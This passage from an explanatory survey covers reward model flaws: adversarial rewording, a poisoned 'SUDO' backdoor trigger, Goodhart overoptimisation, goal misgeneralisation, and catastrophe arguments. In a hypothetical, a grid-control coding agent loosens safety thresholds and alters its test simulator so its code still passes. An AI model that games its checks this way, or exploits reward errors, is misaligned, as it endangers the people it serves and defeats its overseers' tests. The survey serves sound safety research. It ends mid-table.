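An input can also be unfamiliar only in its wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a pair if it ranks the better response first, but reverses the order after a change that would not alter a person's preference. The paper tests four reward models with three kinds of change:

- *Synonyms.* A program finds the words to which the score is most sensitive, by measuring its gradient at each token. GPT-4o rewrites those words without changing the meaning, and the process repeats until the ranking flips.
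- *Added phrases.* The better response gets a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and the worse one gets a line calling it helpful and safe.
- *A trigger word.* One of the models had learned from data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. Adding the word "SUDO" to a question about peaches made it prefer Georgia to the correct answer, California.

All three methods could reverse a model's rankings, even for models near the top of public leaderboards. The synonyms are the most worrying, because an added warning arguably changes what a response means, and the trigger works only if someone has tampered with the training data. The tests used only pairs whose ranking the changes had flipped, so accuracy on them starts at 0% by construction and doesn't show how often ordinary rewording flips a ranking. Even rare flips matter, though, if an optimiser is searching for the score's errors.

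### Finding out what a score responds to

Engineers could check for shortcuts directly if they could read the features behind a score. This is difficult because a single activation usually contributes to many unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a vector of activations x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

z = TopK(W(x − b))  and  x̂ = Dz + b

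The matrix W produces one number for each feature, and TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is one feature's activation pattern. Training adjusts W, D and b so that x̂ stays close to x. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something recognisable.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on a safety reward model, with 64 active at a time. To find the features connected with safety, they compared each one's total activity in preferred responses, h⁺, with its total in rejected ones, h⁻:

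s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores 0.02. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety. In a separate check, its ratings exactly matched human ratings for over 80% of 500 features.

Shi and colleagues used 32 of these features to rank the training pairs by how strongly they favoured safe behaviour. When they reversed the labels of a small share of the top pairs and retrained the reward model, it became much worse at judging safety, but its judgement of ordinary chat hardly changed. They had therefore found the data responsible for the safety scores, and the same method could be used to clean a dataset or to sabotage one.

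A reward model can also compute its score directly from such features, as in the design by Zhang and colleagues. When they changed the weight on one safety feature, scores rose for safe answers to safety-related questions and barely moved elsewhere. The model performed well on a standard benchmark, scoring 73.6%, compared with 68.4% for a version whose feature layer started from random numbers.

Their examples also suggest that the score may rely on shortcuts. One feature that raises the score responds to calculations and programming, so technical text may score higher whether or not it is correct. Another, which GPT-4o described as ethical considerations, also responds to the standard line inviting the user to ask more questions, so polite stock phrases may raise the score too.

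*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses sparse autoencoders to repair scores as well as to explain them. One method turns down the features that became unusually active in altered text. The other learns a small correction to the score from all the features. On a Llama-based model and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the learned correction fixed 81% of the pairs flipped by added phrases and left 96% of the original pairs correctly ranked. It fixed only 21% of the pairs flipped by synonyms. Turning features down fixed 30% of those, but made the model misrank 14% of the pairs it had ranked correctly. On a Qwen-based model, turning features down lowered accuracy on a general benchmark from 83% to 60%.

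The difference makes sense because a fixed phrase activates the same few features each time, while synonyms change many features slightly. So the repair works best against fixed phrases, which engineers could also find with a text search.

### Penalising known shortcuts

If engineers already suspect a shortcut, they can train the score to ignore it. The loss that Ye and colleagues use is, for each pair,

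−log σ(gap − λ₁K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations)

where σ is the Bradley-Terry formula and the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's. K is close to 1 if the two responses are alike in length, tone and other listed features, and close to 0 if they are very different. The first term therefore demands a larger gap when a shortcut cannot explain the preference. The second penalises any correlation, across a batch of responses, between the score and each listed feature.

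Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1. At a gap of 1, this makes the update for two similar responses only about 7% larger than for two very different ones, so most of the effect probably comes from the second term. The correlations with length, tone and sycophancy did fall almost to zero, which was the immediate aim.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. On RM-Bench, which tests for reliance on style, the new model scored 71.0% and the best earlier model in the comparison scored 70.1%. On the hardest pairs, where the worse answer has the more impressive style, the new model scored 46.9%, which is still below chance. Removing the average correlation with length evidently doesn't prevent style from determining which answer scores higher in individual cases.

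The penalty also requires someone to identify the shortcuts correctly in advance. A longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete, and a score uncorrelated with length may lose that information. The features that Ye and colleagues extracted for their penalty include ratings of creativity and helpfulness, qualities that many people would want a reward model to favour.

### Asking people for their reasons

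Hwang and colleagues add a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", and use it to divide the score in two. A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the reward model represents the trajectory as a vector φ. The part of φ that points along ψ is

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

and the remainder is φ⊥. Suppose the reason points along the first of two axes, and the score is the sum of both coordinates. If the preferred trajectory is (3, 2) and the other is (1, −2), the total gap is 6, of which 2 comes from the reason and 4 from everything else. Training requires the reason's part to predict the label, and in the stricter of two versions it also pushes the remaining gap towards zero. The model can then no longer explain the choice by colour, unless colour and size point in the same direction.

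Hwang and colleagues trained this version on two tasks, one where the larger cube was red and one where it was blue. Accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours was 82%, compared with 60% for a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons. It was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, and it reached 91% with twice as many comparisons. Models trained without reasons gained little from the extra data. With four tasks the advantage was smaller (77% compared with 71%), and on one task the reasons slightly reduced accuracy.

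These experiments are a best case, because a program wrote the reasons, which were always the true ones. People can be wrong about why they chose something. If dispatchers unknowingly prefer trips with smoother video and say those trips looked safer, training will tie "safer" to smooth video. Reasons can correct for a coincidence in the data, but are much less likely to correct for a bias that people don't know they have.

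### What the person had in mind

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) infers the reason behind a person's demonstration instead of asking for it. If a person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, the robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage. The method gives a language model the person's demonstrations and some ordinary movements, and prompts it for an intention that explains the difference. When a new object appears, the method uses the language model to judge whether the object plays the same role as one from training. If a robot has learned to pack a paintbrush and the intention is to pack art supplies, modelling clay is treated like the paintbrush, but a toothbrush isn't.

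The learned reward never changes, but the language model determines how it applies to new objects. In simulated tests with more than 50 unseen objects, this method predicted people's preferences better than matching objects by appearance or name, beating the next best method by 20% in the two harder tasks and by 7% in the two easier ones. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may infer an intention that is too broad or too narrow, and that the method cannot yet abstain when the model's inference is uncertain.

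Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps that uncertainty. It applies to rewards that designers write by hand, and it treats the written reward as evidence about their intentions only in the situations they had in mind. The agent assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in those situations:

P(designer writes w̃ | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w · φ(w̃))

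Here φ(w̃) lists the features, such as minutes on the road, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the designer's situations. β measures how reliably designers choose well. The agent uses Bayes' rule to combine this formula with its prior beliefs about w.

Suppose the delivery company tests its van in a dry August and writes a reward of −1 per minute that doesn't mention floodwater. The amount of floodwater in φ is zero whatever reward the company writes, so the formula gives the same result for any true weight on flooding. The omission is therefore no evidence that the company is indifferent to floods, and the agent's beliefs about flooding don't change.

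Now the van has to choose between a flooded street that takes 10 minutes and a dry one that takes 13. If the agent considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 on the flood equally likely, the flooded street scores −20, −10 or 0. The average is −10, which beats the dry street's −13, so an agent that averages over its uncertainty still takes the flooded street. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their agent plan for the worst plausible reward instead. The flooded street then scores −20, and the van takes the dry one. In their test, a simulated robot planned routes over terrain that included lava, which the designer had not considered. The robot crossed the lava when it followed the written reward literally, and mostly avoided it when it planned for the worst case.

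The same caution would make the van avoid a newly built bridge, because the agent cannot tell harmless novelty from dangerous novelty without asking someone. The agent must also have a feature that detects the novelty. If its network represents a flooded street as a wet one, the van will drive into the water.

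## What happens when an agent optimises an imperfect score

Suppose a language model can give three answers to a question. Answer A is correct and clear, B is correct but muddled, and C is wrong but confident and neatly laid out. The reward model has learned to favour confident, tidy text, so it scores C slightly above A.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
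| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Optimisation multiplies each answer's probability by exp(βr), where r is the proxy score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, as in the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty. Here β is the inverse of the earlier β, so a higher β means stronger optimisation.

| β | A | B | C | Average proxy score | Average true quality | KL divergence |
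|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.639 | 0.429 | 3.51 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table. True quality peaks at about 0.862, near β = 28, and then falls well below its starting level.

This happens because the odds between two answers change by a factor of exp(β × the gap between their scores). The score correctly ranks A above B, by 0.14, and wrongly ranks C above A, by only 0.02. At β = 10, the odds of A against B have grown fourfold and the odds of C against A by only 22%, so most of the change is an improvement. Once B's probability is close to zero, raising β further mainly shifts probability from A to C. At β = 300, the odds of C against A have grown by a factor of 403.

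This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimisation is the range in which the proxy score rises while true quality falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the underlying change as a breakdown in the correlation between the two. Under the starting policy, the three answers' scores have a correlation of 0.88 with their quality, which would look excellent in a test. At β = 100 the correlation is almost exactly −1, because only A and C are left and the score ranks the worse one higher.

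*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why such errors tend to survive training. Strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score is least reliable. If people judge random pairs of answers from the starting policy, only about 2% of the pairs will compare A with C.

The same fall can happen without further training. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The kept answer has an average quality of 0.844 when n is 4, but only 0.466 when n is 100, because 87% of batches of 100 contain C at least once and C always has the highest proxy score.

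### The first measured curves

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many outputs, and asking people to judge them would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

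The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted was

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 7.4 and is back where it started at about 55. The numbers a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the gold score. Best-of-n reached its peak, and began its decline, at a lower divergence than reinforcement learning.

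Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods of this kind, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

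### A ceiling set by the data

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as the smaller of √K and √(log M), where K is the maximum divergence allowed between the policy and its starting point, and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

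Their mathematical model is very simple. The true quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. The starting policy knows nothing about quality. The average gain is then at most

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof derives a separate limit from each quantity.

- *Divergence.* Raising the average of a bell curve by s standard deviations requires a divergence of at least s²/2. A gain of 2 therefore costs at least 2, and a gain of 4 costs at least 8.
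- *Data.* M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The agent has no information about any others, so on average it gains nothing by choosing one of them. It can do no better than the best relevant response among those 2M, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is on average no more than √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

Aouad and colleagues also show that an agent can get close to this upper limit. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a full ranking when the labels are accurate. The agent then picks the best response from a random group of relevant ones, whose size is set by K. For large K and M, this comes within a factor of √2 of the limit. Noisy labels give the same result with enough data, because a response's share of wins still indicates its rank.

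The maximum gain rises very slowly with data. If every response is relevant, 600 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow up to 5.2. Ignoring constants, doubling the maximum for 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data. They then optimised against each proxy over 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, using both best-of-n and the exp(βr) reweighting from the example above. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any strength of optimisation.

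With accurate labels, a straight line in √log M explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M fit the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did. The advantage of √log M over log M was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies. The experiment is strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence that they follow √log M rather than log M.

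The experiment also used the gold score to find each peak, which a company with only human labels cannot do. It reweighted existing responses without training a policy. It added data by adding prompts, so the effect of more labels cannot be separated from the effect of more varied prompts.

The law implies that the divergence budget should grow with log(pM). A company that collects ten times as many comparisons can add about 2.3 to its budget, or roughly ten times as many candidates in best-of-n sampling. With 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising at a budget of about 13.3 if every response is relevant, or 8.7 if one in a hundred is. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the law is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting the first one.

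The proof also predicts a plateau, whereas the measured curves fall. Its proxy scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, so optimising that score harder never lowers average quality. A trained network has no such guarantee. In the example, C's score is 0.24 above its true quality, so if the agent's budget is large enough, quality falls after the plateau.

### Why the tail of the error matters

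The bell curve also makes extreme values very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a proxy score equal to the true quality V plus an error X that is occasionally enormous. Such an error has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that the probability of X exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Stock market returns are a well-known example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

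Suppose an agent wants to add at least 10 to its average score by exploiting errors. It can find outputs whose error exceeds some large number t and produce them with probability 10/t. The table shows the divergence this requires for a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and for a light tail, where that chance is exp(−t).

| Error exceeds | How often the agent uses it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
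|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the score's errors are heavy-tailed, the agent can get the same gain with almost no divergence from the starting policy by using larger errors less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is on average barely better than the starting policy, because it behaves the same way nearly all the time. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the theorem shows only that optimisation can fail to improve true quality.

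A divergence limit therefore cannot guarantee good results when errors are heavy-tailed. The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist within the limit, though training may not produce them. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the divergence penalty raises average quality without bound.

Independence is a stricter condition than having errors that average zero at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality follows a standard bell curve. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 have errors that average zero with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error. As the score threshold rises, nearly all the outputs above it are mediocre ones with large positive errors, and their average quality approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the better mediocre outputs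 are more likely to pass a high threshold.) The errors in the three answers aren't independent of quality either, since the worst answer has the largest error.

Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, and both looked light-tailed. The models scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and most of the score distributions were close to a bell curve. The researchers also searched for texts that would get unusually high scores from one of the models. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would have had a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by about 0.02. Heavy tails are therefore probably not why the gold score fell in the earlier experiments. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality is the likelier cause, but allow that other reward models, or a better search, might show heavy tails.

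A bounded score removes the problem of heavy tails, but it can make an agent indifferent to the size of large losses. If a share-trading agent's reward stops rising at a profit of a million dollars and stops falling at a loss of a million, the agent has no reason to prefer losing a million to losing a billion.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a stronger conclusion from related results that compare the tails of the error and the true goal. Optimisation stays useful when the goal's tail is heavier, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets relatively heavier. Developers can't calculate which case they are in because human preferences are too complex to write down. Maier and colleagues infer that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that optimisation needs a limit set on principle. Their inference goes beyond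 the theorems, which cover particular families of distributions. Developers can also look for the point where further optimisation starts to do harm by asking people to judge outputs at intervals during training, as long as people can still tell good outputs from bad ones.

### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Such a proxy would be safe at any strength of optimisation. A proxy is hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

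Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Leaving out the kitchen can then make the proxy rank one option above another with equal true reward, but never above one with higher true reward.

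The proxy is no longer safe when the robot can act at random. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time raises the proxy score from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true score from 1 to 0.5. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen every time and the attic 99% of the time earns a proxy score of 1.99 and a true score of 2.99. Always cleaning the attic and bedroom, but not the kitchen, earns 2 on both, so gaining the last 0.01 on the proxy could lower the true score by 0.99.

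Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores all policies equally. If the set of policies is finite, an unhackable proxy outside these two cases always exists. This exception doesn't apply to language models, because they sample words from probabilities that can vary continuously, which makes their set of policies infinite.

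The definition is probably too strict to use as a practical test. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only reversals involve policies that training would never find, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, taken from *Correlated Proxies*. A proxy that correlates with true reward under the starting policy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy. The proxy in the three-answer example is hackable by this definition too, since always choosing C gives a quality of 0.4 and the starting policy gives 0.743.

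### The argument that fixed objectives lead to catastrophe

None of these results establishes how bad the outcome can get. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the outcome tends to be catastrophic if the agent is sufficiently capable. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. Their argument concerns fixed objectives, which designers specify before the agent learns about its environment.

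In one example, an electricity company gives a coding agent control of the software that runs its grid. The agent's objective rewards fewer outages and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be much safer, because it couldn't write code good enough for anyone to accept.

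Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents. One follows a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences, such as doing nothing, and the world stays roughly as good as it is now. The other is highly capable but maximises an objective unrelated to what people want, and they assume the result is far worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two levels. Their theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that an objective must contain to keep a capable agent above the threshold:

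bits needed ≥ D / a

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses. The first lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with a probability equal to the average true reward from maximising an unrelated objective plus half that reward's standard deviation. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.000001, D is about 9 bits. If a is also at most one in a billion, the objective needs at least 9 billion bits.

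Intuitively, the division by a arises because the agent may be unable to bring about a safe outcome that the designers identified in the objective. It will then take whichever attainable outcome the objective ranks highest. The designers therefore need to rank an attainable safe outcome above the dangerous ones in every case, so the objective has to contain a contingency plan with about 1/a entries.

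The theorem relies on several conditions:

- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that truly maximises the fixed objective.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good tells the agent nothing about any other.
- The rewards are also independent of what the agent is able to bring about.
- The number of bits is large only if each outcome is rarely attainable or maximising an unrelated objective nearly always ends badly.

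Marklund and colleagues show that such objectives can still be useful. Their theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, applies to an agent held close to a harmless starting policy by a divergence penalty. Some objective and some strength of optimisation will do better than the harmless policies, however few bits the designers can provide, as long as some of those policies are better than others. Limited capability can therefore be both safe and useful. The three answers follow the same pattern, with quality rising from 0.743 at the start to 0.824 at β = 10, then falling to 0.429 at β = 300. But the theorem only proves that a suitable objective and strength exist. It doesn't establish how large the improvement is, or how a company could find the right strength for the objective it has.

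The most obvious premise to dispute is that rewards are independent. Someone who learns that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that a blackout in another is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to known groups of outcomes, where every outcome in a group has the same reward, but they still assume that the groups are independent. They acknowledge that real preferences are unlikely to fit this pattern and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

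The premise that safe outcomes are hard to attain is also doubtful. In the grid example, an agent that does nothing leaves the company as well off as before. If the outcome shows whether the agent did nothing, an objective that ranks inaction highest is safe and takes very few bits to specify. But that objective is useless, so the argument is strongest for agents that must achieve something new.

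The number of bits may be less daunting than it sounds, because D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But if one outcome in a million is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 20 bits. Comparisons supply at most one bit each, so they could not realistically supply a total of 9 billion bits. That total is only about 1.1 gigabytes, though, and language models read far more text than that in training. How much of that text is usable information about what people want is an open question.

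A trained agent may also not maximise anything once it is in use. Marklund and colleagues say that systems with frozen parameters do not explicitly optimise an objective, and that future work should establish when they are safe. Their theorem is a good reason not to give a near-perfect optimiser a short, fixed description of good outcomes. Whether it applies to a particular AI system depends on how far the system's knowledge of human preferences generalises, which the theorem mostly leaves out.

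### Limiting divergence

In the three-answer example, a divergence limit of 0.6 would stop training close to the peak, and a limit of 3.5 would allow most of the damage. A limit protects more against rarer errors. Always choosing C produces a divergence of 3.9, because C starts with a probability of 1 in 50. If C started at 1 in a million, the divergence would be 13.8.

How engineers enforce the limit seems to matter less than where they set it. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Stopping training at that divergence would have worked about as well.

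KL divergence can also measure the wrong kind of change. A van that turns on to a railway line has changed one action out of hundreds, but everything that follows is different. Kwa and colleagues cite a proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues to limit changes in the situations an agent reaches instead of in its action probabilities. This would detect the effect of turning on to the railway line, but the result about heavy tails applies to this kind of KL limit too.

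### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much. For J models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average error is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance from 1 to 0.6, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.505. Averaging two independent models would reduce it to 0.5. Reward models built on the same language model are likely to share errors because they inherit its biases.

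Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the winner of a best-of-n search can be overrated on average. If the errors have light, bell-curve-like tails and the models have no constant bias on the prompt, the limit is √(2v log n). If the models' average error follows a bell curve, v is its variance. The five models in the example can search about 2,150 candidates with the same limit as a single model searching 100. An ensemble therefore postpones overoptimisation, but a larger search can cancel the benefit.

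Engineers sometimes treat disagreement between the models as a warning sign. Disagreement reveals errors that the models don't share, which averaging already reduces, but not the shared errors that remain after averaging. If five models all give C a score of 0.64, its quality could be 0.64 with no error or 0.4 with a shared error of 0.24. Afrin and Shihab prove that without further assumptions, no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these cases. Engineers need an outside measure of quality, but they can't distinguish errors in that measure from errors the models share. Two outside measures with independent errors, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a judge from outside the ensemble, solve this problem.

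### Pessimistic scores

A pessimistic score is lower when the reward model is uncertain. The simplest version takes the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models. If three models give A scores of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, and give C scores of 0.30, 0.64 and 0.98, A ranks higher under the pessimistic score even though C has the higher average. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) similarly takes the lowest of the implicit rewards from several trained policies and adds a KL penalty.

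*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a probability distribution over scores, from which engineers can calculate a single effective reward. One way is to plan for an unfavourable distribution close to the predicted one. For a bell curve, this means subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. If A has an average of 0.62 and a variance of 0.001, and C has an average of 0.64 and a variance of 0.04, subtracting the variance gives 0.619 for A and 0.60 for C, so A scores higher.

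Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that supports pessimism. It shows that a policy trained on the best estimate of the reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the comparisons cover the right responses. But pessimism works only if the models' uncertainty is a good guide to their errors. If all three models give C a score of 0.64, the minimum is also 0.64. Taking the minimum doesn't remove heavy tails either. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for each of three independent models, the chance that all three exceed t is 1/t⁹, which is far smaller but still heavy-tailed.

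### Collecting fresh comparisons

Optimisation makes a score's errors more common in the agent's output, and so easier for people to find. Under the starting policy, about 2% of random pairs consist of A and C. At β = 100 the figure is 36%, so people comparing the agent's latest answers would soon give the reward model data showing that A is better.

This defence avoids assumptions behind two of the pessimistic results. Aouad and colleagues' law assumes that nobody uses information about quality to choose the pairs, and they leave the alternative to future work. Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed objective, and they suggest that learning preferences continually could reduce the risk without giving up capability. People could give feedback as the agent acts, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues don't prove that this would prevent catastrophe.

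There is less evidence about repeated rounds of this kind than about optimisation against one fixed score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that earlier work had not systematically studied overoptimisation across such rounds. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots. New labels correct only mistakes that people can recognise, so if C's error is too subtle for the people comparing the answers, C will keep its high score in every round. In the grid example, the comparison that exposes the error might come only after the blackout.

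## What a trained agent comes to pursue

Even if the delivery company's score rates each trip exactly as the company would, training can still produce a van that pursues something else. Training makes the choices that led to high reward more probable, but it never writes the company's goal into the network. The network keeps whatever calculations led to those choices.

Suppose an agent is trained to drive to customers in a town where every customer lives next to a red postbox. A policy that reads addresses and a policy that drives to red postboxes make the same trips and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. In a town where the postboxes are elsewhere, the postbox policy will drive skilfully to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations.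 It can happen even when every reward score is correct, unlike failures caused by a shortcut in the reward model.

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still cleared the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note that putting the coin elsewhere in 2% of training levels was enough to prevent this.

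### What maze agents learn to want

CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not which goal it will learn when several fit the rewards it received in training. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that search small mazes for an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent had 200 steps to find the object, and received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step.

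Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object for another 3 million steps, which gave 96 more agents. To test an agent's preferences, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, using 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that had never earned a reward.

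The agents chose fairly consistently between pairs of objects, even though nothing in this training required such a choice. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the gap between two scores into the probability that the agent would reach one object rather than the other. For this test they added 190 agents that had also seen unrewarded objects in training. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Because the scores come from the agent's own choices, this figure measures how consistent the preferences are, not how well they could have been predicted from the training.

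Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses went mainly for crosses, but one trained on red diamonds went mainly for red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Earlier research had found that image networks of this type tend to classify by shape, so a different network might have learned different goals from the same rewards.

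Early goals also persisted through later training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to pursue crosses. But it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds to other objects, although it had received no reward for either feature for 3 million steps.

An early goal could also block a later one. After training on red diamonds and then red crosses, an agent valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses, and its preference for red grew stronger. Some agents were already pursuing one of the new object's features, so their rewards barely dropped when the object changed. In such cases, reversing the two stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences. When the two objects had no feature in common, the order made little difference.

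### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. If that sum is v, the agent reaches the object with probability

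p = 1 / (1 + exp(−v))

The simulation then adjusts the ten numbers to increase

J = p + τ h(p)

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5. This second term stops the values from growing forever, so training ends when v reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's best fit for τ was 0.698, which gives a final value of about 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the object.

Suppose the final value is 1.4, every feature starts at zero, and all features learn at the same speed. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross a value of 0.7 each. The table shows what happens when the agent trains on a red diamond first.

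| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
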